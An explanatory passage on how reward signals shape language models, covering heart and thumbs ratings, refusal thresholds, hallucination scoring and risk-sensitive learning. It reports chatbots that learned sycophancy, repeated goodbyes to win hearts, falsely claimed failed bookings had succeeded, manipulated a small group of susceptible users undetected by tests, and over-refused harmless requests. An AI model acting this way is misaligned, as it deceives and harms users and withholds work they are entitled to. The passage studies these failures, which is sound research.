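$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{good}) \times P(\text{heart} \mid \text{good})$$

Suppose 90% of factual answers are good and 0.05% of the good ones earn a heart, while 60% of friendly farewells are good and 0.5% of the good ones earn a heart. The probability of being good and earning a heart is then 0.045% for a factual answer and 0.3% for a farewell. A reward model that predicted these probabilities perfectly would score the farewell almost seven times higher, although the farewell is less likely to be good.

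Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, P[Love]'s average score predicted the rate of hearts from real users well, with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues then used it to train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live test, with at least a million user prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" |
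|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised the rate from about 1,000 hearts per million responses to 1,280. The researchers calculated that the true increase was probably between 19% and 37%, and between 1% and 19% for the moderate version. They treated every prompt as independent, so these ranges are probably too narrow if the same people sent many prompts.

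Goodbyes increased because users often gave a heart as they were leaving, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both trained models learned to close conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. The researchers reported no visible reward hacking in the moderate version because it did not repeat itself in this way, but its goodbyes had almost tripled. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one.

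Counting silence as 0 also put valid refusals at a disadvantage. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, and P[Love] sometimes scored valid refusals low. This bias discourages refusals, whereas safety penalties can make a model refuse too often. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the data that caused the bias, but this helped only slightly. They left most of that data in and relied on the safety reward model to compensate, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

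The data also included ratings from users trying to cause harm. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user's votes can plant falsehoods in test models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In that data, Meta's users could only leave a heart or stay silent, but ChatGPT's users can also press a thumbs-down button. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

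OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the causes of the sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

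OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither post separates the effects of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

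A thumbs-down can be reliable even when the ratings as a whole favour flattery. Users give a thumbs-down when they notice a fault and dislike it, so they don't flag an answer that pleases them when they needed to hear something else.

The same limitation affected the checks before release. OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were poorly suited to finding a fault that users might reward. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the ratings look good, and to give more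 weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Simulated users and false bookings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored how much worse the effects of training on user ratings could become. They used language models to simulate users, who talked with a chatbot and gave some of its responses a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the cycle several times. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training.

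In one scenario, the user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot told them about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

The users had reason to be unhappy, since the booking had failed. But their ratings penalized the chatbot for honestly reporting the failure, and it could avoid the penalty by lying. A real traveller would eventually discover the lie, but only after rating the conversation, so training on the rating alone would miss that later disapproval.

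In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as wanting to use drugs. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else.

A minority this small can have this effect because the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. Suppose each user gives +1 to the kind of response they like and −1 to the other kind. The average rating is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 if everyone gets sound advice, −0.96 if everyone gets encouragement, and 1 if each group gets what it likes. The gain over sound advice is only 0.04 on average, but it is 2 points in every conversation with a susceptible user. The 98% of users who penalise encouragement do not protect the other 2%, just as penalties under supervision did not stop an agent that could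 see when its supervisor was absent.

Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards, with mixed results. The first, adding standard safety examples throughout training, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking scenario, it stopped the chatbot from falsely telling users that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. The researchers also tried penalising the removed conversations, but no version of the filter was clearly the best.

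Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users in the therapy scenario were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. A test may never trigger the harmful behaviour if it lacks the cues the chatbot uses to recognise susceptible users.

These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers designed the scenarios so that manipulation would be rewarded. They also made susceptible users easy to recognise by including traits such as gullibility in their descriptions, though they report that the results held without such labels. They argue that the simulation does not have to represent most people, because a small minority rewarding harmful answers is enough.

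They expect ratings from paid annotators to be somewhat harder to exploit than ratings from users. Annotators can also be misled, but a model usually has no information about the particular person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot rated by its own user can use the whole conversation to learn what that person wants to hear.

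## Refusing, guessing and the price of not answering

A language model can avoid the penalty for a bad answer by not answering, much as the agents in earlier examples avoided penalties by ending the episode. It can abstain by refusing a request that might be dangerous or by saying "I don't know" to a question it might get wrong. A model that maximises its expected score abstains whenever answering would score lower on average than abstaining.

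### When refusing pays

Suppose helping with a harmless request earns 1 point, helping with a harmful one costs 20, and refusing scores 0. If q is the chance that the request is harmful, helping is worth

$$(1-q) - 20q = 1 - 21q$$

This is positive only if q is below 1/21, or 4.8%, so the model should refuse a request that is 93% likely to be harmless. The developer can make the model less cautious by deducting 1 point for refusing a harmless request. Refusing is then worth −(1 − q), and helping is better if q is below 1/11, or 9.1%.

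| Chance of harm | Help | Refuse, no charge | Refuse, charge of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.58 | 0 | −0.98 |
| 7% | −0.47 | 0 | −0.93 |
| 12% | −1.52 | 0 | −0.88 |

At a 7% chance of harm, the penalty for refusing changes the best choice from refusing to helping. With this penalty, helping is the best choice whenever the chance of harm is below 9.1%. Halving the penalty for harm to 10 instead would give the same threshold.

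Group-relative training can cancel the difference in size between these rewards and penalties. Each group contains attempts at a single request, which the grader treats as either harmful or harmless. Attempts score 1 or 0 if the request is harmless and −20 or 0 if it is harmful. Because each group has only two possible scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the 20-point penalty count no more than the 1-point reward. If a model cannot tell the harmful versions of a request from the harmless ones, training then pushes it to help whenever fewer than half of the versions are harmful. To keep the threshold at 4.8%, the developer could stop dividing by the standard deviation or include harmful requests 20 times as often.

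### Why labels tend to favour refusal

A rater can usually see what is wrong with a harmful answer by reading it. A needless refusal is harder to recognise, because the rater has to work out that the request was innocent and imagine the useful answer that is missing. The rater also didn't need that answer, whereas the user did, which helps explain why users' ratings are biased the other way, against even valid refusals.

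When raters miss needless refusals, the average penalty for refusing falls. If they notice every harmful answer but only 30% of needless refusals, the average penalty for a needless refusal is 0.3 instead of 1, and the threshold for refusing drops from 9.1% to 1.3/21.3, or 6.1%.

False alarms can do more damage. Suppose raters mistake 5% of harmless answers about medicines for harmful ones. If refusing carries no penalty, answering a harmless request scores (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 20) = −0.05 on average. The model then scores higher by refusing every question about medicines, even when it is certain that the user means no harm. A penalty of 1 for needless refusals would prevent this, but only if raters applied it reliably.

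### Remedies from 2022 to 2024

Researchers tried early on to stop one kind of judgement from outweighing the other. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, people chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful response. A bare refusal is rarely the more harmful of the two, so the harmlessness data favours evasion. It also contains little information about what a good reply to a dangerous request would be. The balance between the two datasets then determines how strongly training penalises refusal, although nobody has specified that penalty explicitly.

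*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) made the price explicit. It trains one model to predict reward, R, for helpfulness and another to predict cost, C, for harm. Training maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, d:

$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$$

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the cost of harm counts against reward. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. If each harmful answer has a cost of 1 and each harmless one a reward of 1, the model should answer when the chance of harm is below 1/(1 + λ). A multiplier of 5 gives a threshold of 16.7%, and a multiplier of 20 gives the 4.8% threshold mentioned earlier.

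The developer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but its size now depends on the training prompts. Adding more prompts from people trying to provoke harm raises the average cost, which raises λ. The model then refuses more ambiguous requests, including innocent ones.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) broke a safety policy into small rules. A language model checks whether simple statements about each response are true, such as that it refuses or judges the user. If the policy calls for an answer, a refusal breaks a rule and loses reward, so the penalty for a needless refusal does not depend on a human rater noticing it.

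Researchers also began to measure needless refusals directly. XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model cannot score well by answering every prompt. OR-Bench, released in 2024, contains 80,000 prompts that models tend to refuse needlessly.

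### Judging the answer instead of the request

These methods mostly left the model to choose between helping and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers. It illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered fully when the request read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. o3 had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which a malicious user can disguise.

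Safe-completion training judges the output. A first stage trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each response, and training multiplies the scores:

$$r = h \times s$$

The safety score, s, is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or, if that would be unsafe, by supporting the user's underlying goals in another way. The table uses invented scores to show how the formula treats four responses to a request for dangerous instructions.

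| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The worst violation scores 0 rather than −20, so the main deterrent is the reward for the safe alternative. If a full answer would have a helpfulness of 1 and a probability v of severely violating the policy, it earns 1 − v on average. That beats the bare refusal when v is below 90%, and the general overview when v is below 40%. Both thresholds are much higher than 4.8%.

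Here v is the chance that the model's own words break a written policy, and the model can reduce it by leaving out details. This dependence on v would be alarming if v were instead the chance that the user is malicious, which a model often cannot know. OpenAI rewrote its policy's rule for illicit behaviour to match, so that it depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier, not on whether the user is asking for instructions. A question about how car thieves work can therefore get a broad overview of well-known methods. The model should still refuse if a user states a clear intent to cause harm.

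Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment, training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the kind of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, a more realistic but less controlled test because those models differ in many other ways. Automated graders scored four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

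In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise. GPT-5 scored 9 points higher than o3 on safety for prompts with unclear intent and 10 points higher for malicious ones. The researchers also asked people to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy.

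| Models compared | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5's remaining failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

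Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the researchers measured it. Their automated scale gave a bare refusal the lowest mark, 1 out of 4, and a response that offered safety information at least 2. Safe-completion training rewards such information, so a higher score was likely. The human comparison is better evidence, because reviewers saw both responses side by side and could see what a refusal had left out. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training did slightly worse on malicious requests in the illicit category, though the extra failures were probably minor.

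According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a growing number of researchers train models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method changes only what the model says when it refuses, not which requests it refuses.

### Refusal rates in late 2026

Recent models rarely refuse clearly harmless requests when developers test them without the filters used alongside them in deployment. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its Claude models in seven languages for a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully and the percentage of harmless requests that it refused. Each model received the requests both with the Claude website's instructions and with no instructions from Anthropic.

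| Model | Harmful responses, no instructions | Harmful responses, website | Needless refusals, no instructions | Needless refusals, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |

For every model, the website instructions reduce harmful responses and increase needless refusals. For Fable 5.1, they prevent 4.86 harmful responses per 100 harmful requests and add 0.34 refusals per 100 harmless requests. If preventing a harmful response is worth 20 times as much as answering a harmless request, the instructions are worthwhile when more than about 0.35% of requests are harmful.

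Fable 5.1 never refused needlessly when given no instructions, but it had the highest rate of harmful responses. Most of the difference from Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such responses strictly and counted many of them as harmful even though they discouraged drug use. A partial answer like this might score well for indirect helpfulness under safe-completion training, so these percentages depend heavily on what a developer counts as harmful.

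Agents that can act on a computer comply with harmful requests more often. As a coding agent, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and completed 98.4% of legitimate but sensitive ones. When it could operate a computer's screen and command line, it refused 85.7% of harmful tasks, compared with 93.8% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November, so these figures no longer describe the company's latest model.

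OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refused fewer harmless ones. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. In terms of the earlier example, the chance of harm, q, is higher for these users, while the penalty for refusing can stay the same.

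Reducing one kind of error can still increase the other. In tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Users may see far more refusals than the system cards suggest, because developers add separate filters around the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Fable 5 with its filters switched on. It refused about 35% of the tasks on a benchmark of long tasks for agents, and the testing company Vals AI found that it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. At the model's release, Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both can be true, since most sessions don't involve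 biology or cybersecurity. When a filter blocks Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A false alarm therefore does less harm, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

### Why guessing pays

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is a main reason models keep producing plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

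"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces factual errors to the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only know it from having seen it. The paper's analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this phase. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then predict text badly.

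Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but 0/1 scoring discourages this. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60, while the second guesses, gets 4 of them right and scores 64.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Admits ignorance | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 9 | 60 | −260 |

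With no penalty, the guesser ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a more graded scale, but might still score "I don't know" below a decent answer that contained a hallucination.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and to penalise wrong answers by t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is c, answering is worth

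$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The refusal example fits the same formula. A penalty of 20 corresponds to a threshold of 20/21, so the model should help only when it is at least 95.2% sure that the request is harmless.

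A developer can get the same result without negative scores by giving 0 for a wrong answer and t points for "I don't know", where t is the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the scores for a right answer, "I don't know" and a wrong answer change from 1, 0 and −3 to 1, 0.75 and 0, which is the same scale shifted and compressed. Some national exams have used one version or the other, including India's engineering entrance exams and earlier forms of the American SAT.

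Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold because no single level of caution is right for every use. One model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better on one test and a bold one on another. They also want the main benchmarks to use this scoring, since a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

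### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

The same scores can serve as rewards in training, but under GRPO the size of the penalty doesn't matter until the model sometimes abstains. Until then, each group of answers has only two possible scores, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. So the developer first has to use examples or instructions to get the model to say "I don't know" some of the time.

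Suppose that eight attempts at one question include four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions.

| Scoring | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty of 3 for wrong answers | +0.76 | −1.68 | +0.15 |

Under 0/1 scoring, training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer. With the penalty, training reinforces "I don't know", because only 67% of the answers were correct and the threshold is 75%. More generally, "I don't know" gets a positive advantage whenever the share of correct answers, among attempts that gave one, is below the threshold t. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the advantage's sign.

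The threshold stops working if the model gives the same answer every time it answers a given question, because whether its answers are correct then varies only between questions. Each group contains either correct answers and abstentions or wrong answers and abstentions, so there are again only two scores and the size of the penalty cancels out. Training then encourages answering whenever more than half of such answers are correct, whatever threshold the developer chose. This most affects confidently held misconceptions.

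Several groups have trained models with versions of this scoring. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The paper reports that this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence, p, along with each answer. The reward is

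$$y - (p - y)^2$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. The best policy is to state the true chance of being right. If that chance is c, an answer with honestly stated confidence earns c² on average, which is never negative, so the model has no reason to stay silent. Ordinary training made the models' confidence less accurate, while this reward made it more accurate without reducing the number of correct answers.

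*CalibraRL* (2026) trains models that answer from supplied documents, and aims to discourage both wrong answers and needless abstention. It estimates confidence from the average probability of the tokens in the answer, which requires no extra attempts. But this average can be high even when the model is unsure of a crucial detail. If nine tokens of an answer have a probability of 0.99 and a tenth, which gives the crucial date, has 0.2, the average is still 0.91.

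A developer can also let the model answer, then use a calibrated confidence score to decide whether to show the answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares this selection method with training the model to abstain. With selection, the developer can change the confidence threshold after training, and the model cannot earn reward by learning to abstain.

### Problems with penalising wrong answers

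A penalty on wrong answers magnifies the grader's mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that an answer that does not match the key may still be valid, because the key may not list every acceptable version. If the grader's errors are random, with a false-reward rate of ρ⁺ and a false-penalty rate of ρ⁻, the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{t-\rho^+}{J}$$

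where J is again 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The table applies this to the rule-based checker and the language-model judge from Gupta and Joshi's survey. Both reject more than 10% of correct answers, and the judge also approves about a third of wrong ones.

| Intended threshold | With the rule-based checker | With the language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 33% |
| 75% | 84% | 82% |
| 90% | Never answer | Never answer |

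At the strictest setting, a model scores best under either grader by saying "I don't know" to every question, even those it is certain about. Some checkers for general science questions approve at most 58% of correct answers. If they approve no wrong answers, any threshold above 58% also makes it best to never answer. A developer who wants a cautious model therefore needs a grader that very rarely rejects a correct answer.

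The model's confidence also needs to roughly match its accuracy. Suppose its confidence is 90% but it is right only 60% of the time. With a threshold of 75%, it keeps answering and loses an average of 0.6 points per question. Training can correct this overconfidence on familiar kinds of question, but may not on unfamiliar ones.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leaves a lot out. Some errors are much worse than others, and a model can express doubt by hedging, omitting a detail or asking a question. In their framework, a long answer counts as an error if it contains even one falsehood. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, has only a 67% chance of being free of errors. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the model should decline to write it, even though a reader would probably find it useful. Scoring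 each claim separately would avoid this and let the model leave out the claims it was unsure about.

A model that can look up facts will be uncertain less often, but when a search finds nothing, 0/1 scoring still favours a guess. Penalties in training may not be enough while developers compete on public rankings that use the same scoring, because a model that has learned to admit ignorance will score lower on them.

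## Loss aversion and unequal learning rates

A developer who raises the penalty for a wrong answer changes the scores. Loss aversion is instead a property of whoever receives them. A loss-averse person or agent weights a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The idea comes from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people choose between gambles. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the theory's value function as

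$$v(\text{gain of } g) = g^{\alpha}, \qquad v(\text{loss of } g) = -\lambda\,g^{\alpha}$$

Here g is the distance between the outcome and the reference point, which separates gains from losses. A payment of $60 is a gain to someone who expected $50 and a loss to someone who expected $70. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with gambles, the median person had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25. With those values, winning $10 is worth 7.6 and losing $10 is worth −17.1. Such a person would risk losing $10 on a coin flip only if they could win at least about $25.

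Researchers dispute how general loss aversion is. Zeif and Yechiam (2025), in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, cite several studies that found no loss aversion when the sums were small. In one of their own experiments, 80% of people accepted an even bet to win or lose a small bonus, which someone who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains (λ = 2.25) would refuse.

### Loss aversion, risk aversion and larger penalties

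A risk-averse person prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average, even when neither option involves a loss. In the value function, this preference comes from α, not λ. A sure gain of $50 is worth 31.3, while an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 28.8. The preference reverses for losses. A sure loss of $50 is worth −70.4 and an even chance of losing $100 is worth −64.7, so the same person prefers the gamble. These values leave out the theory's separate account of how people misjudge probabilities.

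A larger penalty in the reward function can have the same effect as loss aversion if the reference point is fixed at zero. An agent that gives losses double weight treats a score of −1 as an ordinary agent treats −2. The effects differ once the reference point moves. If an agent expects 8 points and gets 5 without making any error, a larger penalty for errors changes nothing, but a loss-averse agent that uses its expectation as the reference point counts the result as a loss of 3.

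An agent can also learn faster from bad surprises than from good ones. This has different consequences from loss aversion, although the two look alike and researchers sometimes call both loss aversion.

### What unequal learning rates do

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, V, of what an action is worth and move it towards each new reward, r:

$$V \leftarrow V + \eta\,(r - V)$$

The difference r − V is the prediction error, and the learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the learner uses the rate η₊ when the reward is better than expected and η₋ when it is worse. If the reward is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the estimate stops drifting when the average upward and downward moves cancel:

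$$\tfrac12\,\eta_+(1-V) = \tfrac12\,\eta_-(1+V) \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{\eta_+-\eta_-}{\eta_++\eta_-}$$

With equal rates, V settles around 0, the true average. If η₋ is twice η₊, it settles around −1/3. There, a good outcome produces a surprise of 4/3 and a bad one a surprise of −2/3, and the two balance because the learner gives the bad surprise twice the weight. The learner behaves as if the bad outcome happened two times in three.

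Doubling the penalty would instead give an average of −1/2. The two changes differ more when the outcome is certain. If an action always brings −1, a learner with unequal rates still reaches the correct estimate of −1, because the estimate stops changing once it matches the outcome. Doubling the penalty moves the estimate to −2.

Unequal rates also matter when no outcome is a loss in the ordinary sense. If a gamble pays 0 or 40 cents with equal chance, the same learner values it at 13.3 cents and prefers a sure 20 cents. The learner has become risk-averse because it underestimates uncertain options.

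### Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this effect into a method, which they developed further in a 2002 article. They multiply good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. Setting κ to 1/3 gives multipliers of 2/3 and 4/3, the two-to-one ratio above. For the ±1 gamble, the estimate settles at −κ. A κ of 0 gives ordinary learning, and a negative κ makes the agent seek risk. As κ approaches 1, the agent comes to judge each action by its worst possible outcome. Neuneier and Mihatsch prove that the method converges for any κ strictly between −1 and 1, though more slowly near the extremes.

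Neuneier and Mihatsch tested it on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash as it got higher. At each step the agent held either the stock or cash. With κ at 0.9, the agent bought the stock in only five of the possible situations, and under the worst-case policy it never bought, because the price could always fall. More moderate values worked better. In 10,000 simulations from a risky starting point, a κ of 0.2 or 0.4 reduced losses without significantly changing the distribution of gains.

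Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalised Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule by applying a utility function to the prediction error. The original rule is the special case in which this function consists of two straight lines. A curved function changes how the agent weighs probabilities as well as rewards, and a suitably shaped curve reproduces several patterns from prospect theory, including different attitudes to risk for gains and losses. In an investment task, the curved version fitted people's choices significantly better than ordinary learning.

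Researchers use such methods in AI partly for safety. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that maximises average reward ignores how widely results vary, so wrong assumptions or an attack can easily destabilise it. Their own rule weights surprises by a smooth curve. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the estimate settles at the mean plus β/2 times the variance, where β is negative for a cautious agent. For example, if the mean is 10, the variance is 4 and β is −1, the estimate is 8.

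However, variance is a crude measure of danger. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) point out in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* that it penalises unusually good results as much as unusually bad ones. For safety, they favour measures based only on the worst part of the distribution.

Learning faster from bad surprises also has no effect until one occurs. The earlier action earned 1 point each time and lost 50,000 about once in 10,000 attempts. Doubling the learning rate for bad surprises lowers the long-run estimate of the action's value from −4 to about −9, but an agent that has never experienced the loss still values the action at +1.

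### Evidence from people and animals

Psychologists fit the two-rate model to people's choices to see whether they learn more from good or bad outcomes. *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* describes an experiment by Niv and colleagues in which 16 people chose among symbols that paid different sums. One symbol always paid 20 cents, and another had an equal chance of paying 0 or 40 cents. According to Mahajan and Seymour, the two-rate model explained the choices better than ordinary learning or a curved utility for money. People who avoided the gamble tended to learn faster from bad surprises, and people who sought it tended to learn faster from good ones.

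Other experiments have found a general tendency to learn faster from good surprises than from bad ones. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) review this work in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, along with studies that found unequal learning rates in monkeys and rodents. When people saw only the result of the option they had chosen, they learned more from good news, which looked like optimism. When researchers also showed them what the other option would have paid, they learned more from bad news about that option. This fits a confirmation bias, in which people learn most from results that support their choice.

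The disagreement is partly about what the rates mean. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the two-rate model for a task that pays 1 or 0, and notes that a higher rate for bad surprises can indicate sensitivity to "losses or non-rewards". Only "non-rewards" is accurate for this task, because the lowest payoff is 0.

A bias can improve choices even though it makes the estimates wrong. If an option pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its estimate settles at

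$$V = \frac{p\,\eta_+}{p\,\eta_+ + (1-p)\,\eta_-}$$

The table shows the gap between the estimates for two options. A wider gap helps a learner whose choices are partly random, because the learner then picks the better option more often.

| Chances of reward | Equal rates | Good surprises count double | Bad surprises count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 80% and 90% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

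A positive bias helps when rewards are rare, and a negative bias helps when they are common. Lefebvre and colleagues credit this finding to Cazé and van der Meer (2013).

A confirmation bias is useful in more situations when the learner sees the results of both options, because it raises the learner's estimate of the better option and lowers its estimate of the worse one. In simulations by Lefebvre and colleagues, learners with this bias earned 1.6% to 5.5% more than learners using an unbiased running average at three levels of randomness in their choices, but slightly less when there was no randomness.

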